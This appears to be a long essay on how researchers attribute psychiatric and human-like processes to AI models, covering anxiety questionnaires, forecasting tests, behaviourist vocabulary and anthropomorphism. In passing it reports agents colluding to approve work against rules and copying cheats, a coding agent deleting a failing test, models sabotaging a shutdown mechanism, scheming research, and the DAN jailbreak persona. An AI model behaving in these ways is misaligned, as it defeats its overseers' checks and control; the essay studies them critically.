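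The word "collusion" can likewise cover several processes. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents had to reject each other's work unless they had seen a full log, which was too long to send. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents usually agreed openly to approve the work anyway. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent typically began approving after the other's approval had earned a bonus. Claude-Opus-4.6 agents mostly broke the rule in parallel without discussing it. Monitoring messages for agreements might catch the Gemini agents but would miss the Claude agents.

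"Contagion" is more useful because it directs attention to who reads whose work and whether each cheat leads to more than one other, which a description of a single agent's context cannot show. But predictions about spread come from measured adoption rates, and the comparison with disease can suggest the wrong remedy. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to spread, found that these ideas failed to spread to agents with explicit warnings. In Vaid's experiments, how well a warning worked depended on how the cheat was labelled. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. A team that relies on warnings therefore needs to deliver them before its automatic checks accept the work.

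## How can a shared process be told from text the model has read?

Unlike a rat in a learned-helplessness experiment, a language model has been trained on text about psychology, including textbooks, clinical questionnaires and patients' accounts of their illnesses. When the model responds to an experiment as people do, it may be giving the response that such text predicts, without sharing the process that produces the response in people. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls the same problem mechanistic substitution, because researchers attribute a response to one mechanism when another produced it.

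This is an objection to process claims, although it also affects how far we should expect a pattern to extend.

### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 statements of a standard anxiety questionnaire, such as "I am tense". GPT-4 rated each statement from 1 ("Not at all") to 4 ("Very much so"), so the total could range from 20 to 80. In people, a total of 37 or less counts as no or low anxiety, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

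With the questionnaire alone, GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average. When a first-person account of a traumatic event preceded each statement, the average rose to 67.8. The account of a car accident raised the score least, to 61.6, and the account of a military trauma raised it most, to 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the reported average fell to 44.4.

Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers and state that language models can't experience emotions in a human way, so they aren't claiming that GPT-4 feels anxious. But their phrase "taking Chat-GPT to therapy" suggests that the exercise relieved a state the story had caused. Their design gives little support to that reading. The score is the sum of 20 responses, one per statement, and they sent each statement in a separate request with the whole story, so nothing carried over from one answer to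 the next.

They also reworded the questions in case the questionnaire was in GPT-4's training data. This guards against memorised answers, but a model that has learned how frightened people describe themselves can answer a reworded question just as well by extrapolating.

Other researchers have drawn bolder conclusions from similar results. Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues induced anxiety, sadness and stress in language models, then lowered the models' ratings with mindfulness exercises. TU Dresden (2026) announced that such models could become a new method for basic research in psychology and psychotherapy. Schulz and Scheuber wrote their paper largely in response to this proposal. Wekenborg and colleagues compare language models to rodents, which help researchers study schizophrenia even though rodents may not have delusions. Their comparison omits that a rodent, unlike a language model,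 has not read descriptions of the symptoms.

### How far text can take a model

A model can extrapolate from what it has read to the result of an experiment it hasn't read about. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models and human experts on recent neuroscience papers, using two versions of each paper's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. On average, the models picked the real version 81.4% of the time and the human experts 63.4%. Several checks found no sign that the models had memorised the papers.

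In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training ended. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large.

Both studies show that models can predict human results from text. There is also direct evidence that changing the text changes how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on different collections of text, then gave them two sets of questions, each asking them to choose between two actions for an AI assistant. One action in each pair was misaligned, meaning it went against what the assistant's developers or users wanted, for instance by avoiding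 shutdown. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the first set, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

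Removing text about AI made misaligned choices rarer, and adding favourable text (about 1% of the total) made them rarer still. The unfavourable documents had a modest effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. The model chose between written options, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would act when using tools.

Human-like biases also seem to originate mostly in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models that had completed this stage and swapped the examples that developers had used to train them further. Across 32 biases, the results depended more on the original model than on the later examples. But the two models differed in size and design, so this comparison can't establish that the text was responsible.

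### Did the history change the model?

Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria for claiming that a state in a machine corresponds to a psychiatric process in people. They use "state" to mean any change in how the machine responds, whether or not it resembles a mental state. Researchers must show that the machine's history caused the change, that only a shared process explains it, and that it matches one theory of the human process better than rival theories.

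The answer depends partly on how the machine acquired its history. A state can arise by description, when the input names or shows it, as a trauma story does. It can arise by consequences, when it results from the outcomes of the machine's own actions and nothing in the input names it. In the yoked experiment, for example, the rewards a copy received changed how fast it learned. Researchers can also induce a state by perturbation, which means directly editing the model's weights or internal activity.

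Groups that respond alike under ordinary conditions can differ under unusual ones, as an experiment on people by Olsson and Phelps shows. Some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow the face. All three groups later showed the same fear response to the face, measured by the electrical conductance of their skin. But when the face appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, only those who had been shocked or had watched a shock still responded.

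To meet the **cause criterion**, researchers compare the model with an identical copy that didn't go through the same history. They repeat the comparison many times because a model's replies are partly random. They also have to establish whether the history changed an ability, such as solving a problem on request, or a disposition, such as choosing riskier options while its abilities stay the same. A questionnaire score alone can't distinguish the two.

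Researchers must also record whether the change lasts. Psychiatrists have long had to ask this about the effects of drugs. In 1958, Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis after taking amphetamine was indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia. In later experiments with volunteers, the psychosis went away within days of stopping the drug. Diagnostic manuals now distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether the symptoms persist after the person stops taking the drug.

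For a language model, the equivalent check is to start a new conversation with no memory file. GPT-4's high anxiety scores would not persist, because they depended on the story in its context. The experiment therefore can't show that the relaxation text treated a lasting condition. It correctly compared GPT-4 with and without the story, but it recorded only a score, so it partly meets the cause criterion.

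### Could a reader have predicted the result?

The **alternatives criterion** follows a practice from clinical neuropsychology. A low score on a memory test may reflect poor memory, poor concentration or deliberate failure, so clinicians look for separate evidence of each. For example, someone who scores far below chance on a test with two options per question probably knew the answers and avoided them.

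Schulz and Scheuber propose a forecasting test for changes caused by text in the model's context. Researchers show the text to models that took no part in the experiment, tell them what will be measured, and ask each to predict the result for a healthy adult who reads the text and, separately, for a language model that reads it. The researchers vary the wording of the request and decide in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match.

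The forecasting models should come from other developers. A copy of the tested model might agree with it only because they have the same weights. A model from another company has little in common with the tested model except the public literature, so agreement between them suggests that the literature is enough to predict the result.

Schulz and Scheuber applied this probe to the anxiety study by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to predict what a person would score after reading the texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation exercises, but they did not reproduce the score for every individual story and exercise. When asked, none of them reported knowing the study, though it could still have been in their training data.

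The forecast means that the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like process from extrapolation, since both would produce the same scores. The forecast doesn't show that the process is absent, though. A clinician could predict that a car-crash survivor would score high on the questionnaire, but that wouldn't mean the survivor wasn't anxious. A model might have learned to predict people's answers by developing some of the computations that produce those answers in people.

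Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose we think there is a 10% probability that GPT-4 has an anxiety-like process, and that the observed rise is 90% likely with or without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the rise is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

which is where we started. A result that was 60% likely with the process and 5% likely without it would raise the probability to about 57%. Researchers need results of that second kind, and a forecast helps them to find out in advance which experiments might produce one.

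A wrong forecast doesn't prove a shared process either. The forecasting models may have misread the request, or their later training may have made their predictions less like the literature. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that predicted effects tend to be too large, which is another reason for caution when only the size is wrong. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the anxiety experiment on the three forecasting models and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after relaxation than any model had forecast. They treat this as a reason to study what happens inside that model, not as evidence of an anxious state.

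The fall after relaxation is not clearly stronger evidence than the rise, even though it looks like a response to treatment. The neuroscientist Solomon Snyder argued that amphetamine psychosis was a model of schizophrenia partly because the same drugs relieved both, but those drugs did not work by describing recovery to the patient. A relaxation exercise given to a language model is more text, and published writing also describes how people feel after relaxing, so the model could have learned the fall from what it read. In Wekenborg and colleagues' data, the mindfulness text more than halved the ratings given by models even when nobody had induced any emotion in them.

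### Changes that training leaves behind

A forecasting model can read a story, an instruction or an agent's log of failed commands, but not a change in another model's weights. For such changes, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model from before the training with the training examples or a written account of the training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading the material was enough to produce the change in behaviour.

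Suppose an agent is trained on tasks where its repairs never work, and it later attempts fewer repairs on new tasks. Researchers could give a copy without this training a description of that history, then set it the same new tasks. If the copy also attempts fewer repairs, the agent may only be following what it has read about repeated failure. If it doesn't, the training had an effect that the description did not. The researchers would also need to check that the copy can use such a description, since a small model may fail to use it. Reading about training can also have different effects from undergoing it, so an unchanged copy is weaker evidence against the text explanation than a missed forecast.

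A told copy also can't rule out that training has led the model to adopt a persona. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports that GPT-4 wrote more negative messages when told to mimic an anxious state than a non-anxious one, so an instruction to act a part was enough to produce the pattern. Rewards may do the same without any instruction. In a study by Miles Wang and colleagues, a model rewarded for bad advice more often named characters such as DAN in its written reasoning. DAN is a persona that users invented to get models to drop their safety rules.

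Researchers can test this explanation by telling a fresh copy of the model to play the character and checking whether the same change appears. If it does, a character learned from text could account for the result. They can also remove an internal feature associated with the character. If the behaviour remains, it did not depend on that feature. Finally, they can repeat the experiment on a learner that has never been trained on language and so has no characters to play.

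### When two theories explain the same behaviour

Even after ruling out extrapolation and personas, researchers would still need to determine which human process the machine shares. Under the **correspondence criterion**, they name a theory of that process and its rivals, then choose interventions for which the theories predict different results. For example, silencing part of a rat's brain distinguished between two theories of helplessness that had made the same predictions in behavioural experiments for decades.

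Schulz and Scheuber work through the example of compulsive behaviour, in which someone repeats an action despite unwanted consequences. The example depends on the distinction between goal-directed actions, which the subject performs for their expected outcome, and habits, which a familiar cue triggers regardless of how much the subject now values the outcome. The same action can be goal-directed, habitual or both, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out, so observing the action isn't enough to tell which it is.

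Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal is acting to get an outcome or acting from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes. Next they return the rat to the lever and withhold the food, so that the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that was pressing to get the food should stop, while a rat pressing from habit should continue. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training and to keep pressing after extensive training.

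In people the evidence is less clear. Gillan and colleagues found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. But when told that some rewards had become worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy participants did. They also knew less about which response earned which reward. The patients' goal-directed control may be weak, or extensive repetition may have made their habits strong enough to override their goals. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through extra training and failed each time, which they take as support for the weak-control explanation.

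An agent could play a machine version of this experiment. Suppose that a blue signal means the agent can earn coins by choosing A, and a green signal means it can earn gems by choosing B. Both rewards are worth points. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then tell both copies that gems are worthless and show them the signals again, without reporting any results. If a copy still chooses B when it sees green, the two theories predict the following:

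| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies keep choosing B about equally | Only the copy with long training keeps choosing B |
| Ask which choice earns which reward | The agent often doesn't know | The agent knows |
| Silence the internal link from the signal to the choice | The agent still chooses B | The agent stops choosing B |

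The researchers could instead devalue the gems without telling the agent, by setting their reward to zero in a separate phase of training. But under plain REINFORCE, a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent might learn nothing about the new value of gems. It would then keep choosing B under either theory. The researchers would have to check that the agent had learned that gems were now worthless before they called the behaviour a habit.

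Extrapolation could also explain the results of the first two tests. Many books describe how long practice turns an action into a habit, so forecasting models may well predict that only the copy with long training will persist. If they do, that result wouldn't be evidence of excess habit. The third test avoids this problem because it changes only the agent's internal activity. The input stays the same, so forecasts based on text can't predict a difference in behaviour.

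The third test is the hardest to run because researchers must find one component that links signals to choices and another that tracks outcomes, and current models usually mix such functions together. Nobody has yet run the full experiment. A third theory, in which repetition alone strengthens habits, makes the same predictions as excess habit in all three tests. A match to the right-hand column would therefore not show whether the habit came from reinforcement or from repetition alone.

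Even a clear match would show only that a particular computation is enough to produce compulsive responding in that agent under those conditions. Researchers would still have to study patients to find out whether the same computation operates in them.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber also applied their criteria to 43 published studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one. They could rate a study "contradicted" on the alternatives criterion if its own data favoured another explanation.

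| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Alternatives (did not apply to one study) | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

No study met all three criteria. Most compared the machine with an identical copy but recorded only a score or some other output, so they partly met the cause criterion. No study of machines trained on text tested the extrapolation explanation with a forecast or a told copy. That explanation did not apply to nine studies, either because the agents had never been trained on text or because every condition received the same input. In twelve of the thirteen contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

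No study that used psychiatric terms for a language model's state had produced that state through consequences alone. This includes the slot-machine study, because its prompts contained hints. The experiments closest in design to animal research used programs that learn by trial and error without training on text, but those experiments rarely tested a theory about humans. Only three studies in the set, including Schulz's own yoked experiment, compared such a theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive.

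Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each rated all 43 studies using a codebook that Schulz and Scheuber had written. GPT-6 Astra went second and did not see the first ratings. For 41 of the studies, the two models agreed on how the state had been induced. They also agreed on the overall class, such as "untested", for 41. They agreed less on the alternatives criterion, which calls for more judgement. No human coder has checked the ratings, and two models using the same codebook may make the same mistakes.

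The audit is better evidence of how researchers design studies than of what machines are like, because an untested process may still be present. AI safety researchers usually want to know whether a model is safe, not whether it works like a person, so their studies aren't at fault for failing the third criterion. But the missing tests often require little work. A forecast takes a few hundred requests to a model, so it is hard to justify basing a process claim on a questionnaire without also making a forecast.

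### If only the pattern matters

A company that deploys an agent may not care whether the agent shares a process with people. If frightening stories reliably change the agent's replies, the company needs to know that either way. If the extrapolation explanation is right, published text about people would even help predict the change. Similarly, Schulz and Scheuber suggest treating a therapy trial on a language model as a forecast of how patients will respond, which researchers can then check against real trials.

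The company would still need evidence for the pattern it cares about. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest adding relaxation texts to conversations in mental health care, but they measured GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire, not how it treated a distressed user. Lin reviews several cases in which a model's description of itself failed to predict its behaviour. Some models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In another study, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences.

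The cause of a pattern matters more when conditions change. If anxiety raises a person's score, we can expect it to affect other things, such as their concentration, and to outlast the conversation. If a story in the context raises a model's score, we have no reason to expect either. Lin describes a study by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated shoppers. When the experimenters raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices had risen too, so its simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as the price first rose. A retailer who assumed that the model responded to prices as people usually do would have been badly misled.

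The same problem arises when an agent seems to protect itself. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction in their prompt to allow shutdown. The original researchers linked this to self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Both explanations fit the original sabotage. But if ambiguity is the cause, clearer instructions should largely prevent it, whereas an agent trying to preserve itself might resist shutdown however clear the instructions were.

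## Does behavioural vocabulary avoid anthropomorphism or conceal it?

"Self-preservation" explains a model's sabotage of a shutdown mechanism in openly mental terms. A writer who wants to avoid such terms might borrow Skinner's vocabulary and say that past reinforcement controls what the model does. More than sixty years ago, psychologists and linguists argued about whether this kind of substitution, in accounts of human speech, removes human assumptions or only hides them.

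### Chomsky's dilemma

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech using terms from animal experiments. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have reasonably clear meanings when a rat presses a bar for food, but argued that their meanings become less clear outside the laboratory.

A behavioural psychologist has to decide what counts as a stimulus. If any physical event that a person could react to counts, nobody has shown that stimuli determine behaviour, because most of what people do has no known regular connection to the events around them. If only events with a regular, reproducible effect count, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour. Chomsky charged that Skinner used both senses, with the strict one making his system look scientific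 and the loose one making it seem to cover human speech.

Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said that the painting was hideous, hung too low or clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could name a different controlling property for each remark, but only after hearing it. A stimulus that we can identify only from the response doesn't help us predict the response.

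"Reinforcement" has the same problem. In *Verbal Behavior*, readers can reinforce a writer centuries later, and people can find it reinforcing to "hear" their own name when nobody has said it. The reinforcing event therefore doesn't have to reach the person, or even happen. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and similar phrases, and that it blurred the differences between them.

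Skinner never replied to Chomsky's review, but a fellow behaviourist, Kenneth MacCorquodale, did. *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (MacCorquodale, 1970) defended the book as a hypothesis that the laws found in animal experiments also govern speech. Scientists often extend laws beyond the conditions in which they first tested them. Many variables act on a speaker at once, so the same painting can prompt different remarks. Not knowing in advance which variable will matter doesn't make "stimulus" a mental term, because an experimenter could vary the painting or the listener to find out.

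This is a fair defence of the programme, but it implies that much of the evidence was still missing. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had already suggested in 1950 how to give "reinforcement" some predictive content. If an event reinforces one action, it should also reinforce others. For example, if praise makes a child tidy up more often, we can predict that it will also make the child read more often, and that prediction may turn out to be wrong.

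### The dilemma applied to agents

It is easier to use "stimulus" strictly for an agent than for a person, because the harness can save everything the model read before a reply, and an experimenter can delete one sentence and run the same model again. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, adding a sentence about which code the system would accept sharply raised the cheating rate. We can therefore say that this sentence partly controlled the agents' behaviour, and we can identify the stimulus before an agent responds. But saying only that "the context" controls an agent would be uninformative, because that is true of nearly everything an agent does.

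"Reinforcement" is harder to use strictly. Developers can record every reward a model received in training, but outsiders rarely have those records for commercial models. An outsider who says that a company's agent "has been reinforced for flattery" is usually guessing from the flattery itself.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, and an engineer remarks that the agent finds passing tests reinforcing. Taken loosely, this means that the agent wants the tests to pass. To give the remark a strict meaning, the engineer could follow Meehl's suggestion and train a copy of the agent in a setting where tests pass only if it first writes a comment in its code. If passing tests reinforce the agent's behaviour, this copy should write such comments more often, while a yoked copy whose tests pass equally often regardless of comments should not. The engineer would also have to withhold any other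 reward for passing, because otherwise the result would show only that the reward had an effect.

Identifying responses can also be difficult. A harness can count an agent's tool calls almost as easily as a switch counts a pigeon's pecks. But whether a reply is a "refusal" or "flattering" depends on what the text means, so somebody has to read it and judge, which leaves more room for that person's assumptions.

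### "Learned incapacity"

TK Lee's term for model refusals, "learned incapacity", shows how easily anthropomorphic assumptions return. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* analyses one 86-turn Korean conversation between Lee and a commercial model, collected in December 2025. The model readily analysed other companies. When Lee requested similar analyses of the model's own provider or its policies, the model repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it couldn't judge without internal documents.

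Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, and presents the term as a description that implies no intentions or internal mechanisms. But Lee's definition departs from this by describing a model that still has an ability but has learned from its training rewards to "selectively abandon the motivation or intention" to use it. Lee also refers to a "belief-like pattern" and the model's "internal conflict state".

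| Wording | What it asserts | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Incapacity" | The model can't do the task | Failure even when the model attempts it, although Lee's definition says that the ability remains |
| "Learned" | Rewards in training caused the refusals | The same test on the model before and after that training |
| "Abandon the motivation or intention" | The model had a motive and gave it up | A theory of what a motive is in a model, and a way to measure one |

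A strict pattern claim would be much narrower: in one long conversation, under pressure from the user, one commercial model declined to assess its own provider more often than it declined similar requests about other companies. "Under pressure" belongs in the claim because Lee repeatedly pointed out contradictions and asked the model to justify them. Lee also chose the material because it contained such refusals, so it cannot show how common they are. Every refusal stayed in the context, so the early ones may have made later ones more likely.

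The narrower claim omits the motive, for which there was no evidence. But it also omits the plausible hypothesis that reward training caused the refusals, which developers would want to know if it's true. Lee explicitly leaves causes to future work, but the word "learned" already implies a cause.

Stating the training hypothesis in strict technical terms also exposes a mistake that the learned-helplessness metaphor hid. In a learned-helplessness experiment, the outcome is the same whatever the yoked animal does. In Lee's account, the model receives a low reward for answering on sensitive topics and can avoid this by refusing, so its reward depends on its action, unlike the yoked animal's outcome. The refusals more closely resemble the behaviour of a rat that presses a bar only when a light is on, which psychologists call discrimination.

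Lee also expresses the idea in equations. Let A be "alignment pressure", meaning the demands that safety policies and training place on the model, and let C be its "competence" at the task. Leaving aside replies in which the model talks about its own role, the probability of a refusal is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

where β determines how sharply refusals respond to the gap between A and C. If the model refuses 88% of the time, β(A − C) must be about 2. If it refuses 12% of the time, β(A − C) must be about −2. The formula can match any refusal rate between 0 and 100%, and Lee infers both A and C from the conversation and the model's responses. Without a separate measure of either, the gap is only another way of writing the refusal rate. Lee does describe these quantities as descriptive coordinates, but then a large gap can't explain why the model refused.

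### Wishful names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such labels, which he called wishful mnemonics, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to achieve, and may mislead themselves and others. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought the name of an early program, the General Problem Solver, had caused needless excitement.

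We can do the same with Lee's equations. If we rename "alignment pressure" and "competence" as "quantity 1" and "quantity 2", the curve stays the same, but a reader no longer has any reason to imagine a conflict inside the model.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were widespread and increasing in work on language models. They describe the tendency to anthropomorphise as automatic and unconscious, even among technical experts. They accept that the terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them may restrict how researchers develop models.

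Neutral code names also have a drawback, because a borrowed term can lead researchers to decades of experiments and known mistakes. Schulz's yoked copies came from the literature on learned helplessness, and a researcher who had called the phenomenon "pattern 34" might never have thought of using them. But a borrowed term becomes wishful when a writer uses it without the controls from the original experiments.

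### A neural network made of goats

De Wynter (2026) criticises human terms more broadly in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*. De Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a tiny neural network in the map editor of Age of Empires II, a strategy game. *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, the project's web page, explains how it works. A goat on grass represents 0, and a goat on a bridge represents 1. The network has two inputs, each with its own weight and a gate that outputs 1 if the input matches the weight. A final gate outputs 1 only if both of those gates do.

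When both weights are 1, the network computes the logical function AND, producing 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. De Wynter also proved that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation, so in principle it could run a language model.

The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* describes how the residents of Greater Boston could do the same by texting one another the intermediate results. Their answer to a question would match the model's, but few people would say that Boston felt afraid because the answer mentioned fear. De Wynter infers that much of what makes a chatbot seem human is its presentation, including smooth language and quick replies in a familiar chat window. Freire and colleagues call a similar effect linguistic pareidolia. Just as people see faces in clouds, they perceive a mind in text that resembles the product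 of human thought, even when the text isn't enough evidence of one.

De Wynter also surveyed 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57% assumed language models had human-like traits. Of the 47 papers that were about such traits, 77% (about 36) concluded that the models had them.

These percentages don't measure how many of the papers were wrong. A high rate of positive findings could reflect circular reasoning, a preference for publishing positive results, or models that have some of the traits as the papers defined them. De Wynter also uses "assume" broadly. According to The Decoder, the term covers even a paper that tries to disprove a model's ability to explain itself, because such a paper supposes that there is a self to explain. But a researcher can test for a trait without believing that the model has it, just as a doctor can test for a disease that a patient probably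 doesn't have.

De Wynter's charge of circularity is stronger when a study has no independent measure. Suppose researchers assume that a model has a moral sense and write a questionnaire to measure it. A high score would support only what they had assumed. A low score could mean that the model has no moral sense or that the questionnaire is bad. Any experiment can have an ambiguous negative result, though, and scientists usually deal with this by testing the instrument separately. Here they could check whether the questionnaire predicts what the model does with tools when a profitable action would harm someone.

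De Wynter proposes a "null" assumption instead. Researchers would assume that a language model is not unique, since another system could perform the same computation, and would set up the experiment without assuming human traits. They would then report that the model produces output Y under condition X, which is a strict pattern claim. De Wynter also asks for explicit measurement criteria, which is a good demand whether or not we accept the argument about goats.

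The strongest reply to the argument from goats is that it has little bearing on which descriptions predict behaviour. If the goats performed the same computation as a coding agent on the same inputs, they would retry the same failed commands. Any description of the agent's pattern of behaviour that was true would also be true of the goats, however odd it sounded. It also sounds odd to say that goats can add, but if they are arranged as an adding machine, it is correct to predict that they will output 5 for 2 and 3.

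The argument is stronger against claims about experience, since it is hard to believe that a city or a herd of goats feels fear because of the calculations it performs, though this intuition may be unreliable. In the comments on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a reader replied that if a program is conscious, it shouldn't matter how slowly it runs or what it runs on. De Wynter claims only that the usual evidence for human traits in models is inadequate, not that models lack them.

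### The lesson of the signing apes

Researchers have made such mistakes with animals that seemed to use language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A scheming AI would covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues find that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, were too ready to attribute human traits to their subjects, and lacked a clear theory to test.

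The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She could have been inventing a compound name, or naming the water and then the bird. A single incident can't distinguish these explanations. Herbert Terrace's group taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first thought he was forming sentences. When they studied video recordings, they found that many of Nim's signs copied ones a teacher had just made.

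An AI researcher might similarly report that a model lied to protect its goal, and quote a dramatic passage from its written reasoning. Before calling this scheming, the researcher would need to know how often it happened, whether the prompt suggested it, and whether the model behaved the same way without a goal to protect. The early ape researchers should have asked the same questions about "water bird".

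Some AI safety studies have such controls, so the comparison applies less to them. A dangerous action is also still dangerous even if "scheming" is the wrong word for it. A company that finds its agent disabling a monitor should respond before anyone settles whether the agent had a plan. But a lasting fix may depend on why the agent disabled the monitor, as with the sabotaged shutdown mechanism.

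Later work with apes is also a reason not to overreact to weak early evidence. The bonobo Kanzi carried out most of several hundred new spoken requests, in tests designed to keep the experimenters from cueing him. This showed more comprehension than a reader of Terrace's criticism might have expected, though it didn't show that Kanzi had human language.

### The opposite error

Scientists who want to avoid overinterpreting behaviour often cite Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, we should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog, Tony, learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony first lift the latch by accident and then get faster over many attempts, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches. De Wynter ends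 by updating the canon for machines.

Critics of the canon argue that it is a poor substitute for evidence. It isn't obvious what makes one faculty "lower" than another, and a single higher process may give a simpler overall explanation than a long list of lower ones. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick recommends accepting only what the evidence supports, and suspending judgement when it fits two explanations equally well instead of choosing the lower one by default. Morgan's conclusion about Tony satisfies this rule because he based it on watching the dog learn.

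The ranking of faculties is even less clear for language models. When an agent repeats a teammate's cheat, imitation may seem a lower process than inferring that cheating is allowed, so Morgan's canon would favour imitation as the explanation. Vaid's experiment, in which there was no cheat to imitate, is better evidence of the cause than this ranking could be.

Frans de Waal's objection to anthropodenial rests on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share recent ancestors, so when they behave alike in similar circumstances, it's simpler to suppose that similar processes are responsible than that each species evolved its own. This argument doesn't apply to language models, which have no such ancestry. Their main link to people is human writing, which, under the extrapolation explanation, can produce similar behaviour without a shared process.

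De Waal's more general warning does apply to AI, because a researcher who rules out a capacity in advance will not test for it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the opposite error to anthropomorphism, which is to treat a model's training to predict text, or its lack of a body, as proof that it has no access to meaning. The paper credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited areas, such as reasoning over several steps, but denies that they understand through experience as people do. This position separates what a model can do from what it feels, a distinction that dismissive arguments often miss.

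People can also underestimate models by testing them unfairly. One form of this, which Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), is to treat a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. For instance, researchers had found that models did badly on some sentences with nested clauses, but only the people in the comparison had received training in the task. When Andrew Lampinen gave larger models a short prompt with examples, these models outperformed the people.

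Another mistake is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from ours. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, by using sines and cosines. Nobody adds hours this way, so the network doesn't share a process with people, but it can still do the sums. Similarly, an agent that doesn't learn from reward the way a pigeon does may still be able to learn from reward.

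### A translation test

In *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019), Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina recommended using "rich" terms such as "awareness" and "theory of mind" cautiously rather than banning them. These terms have demanding meanings in psychology and can affect how the public regards a machine. Their advice also suits behavioural terms such as "helplessness" and "addiction".

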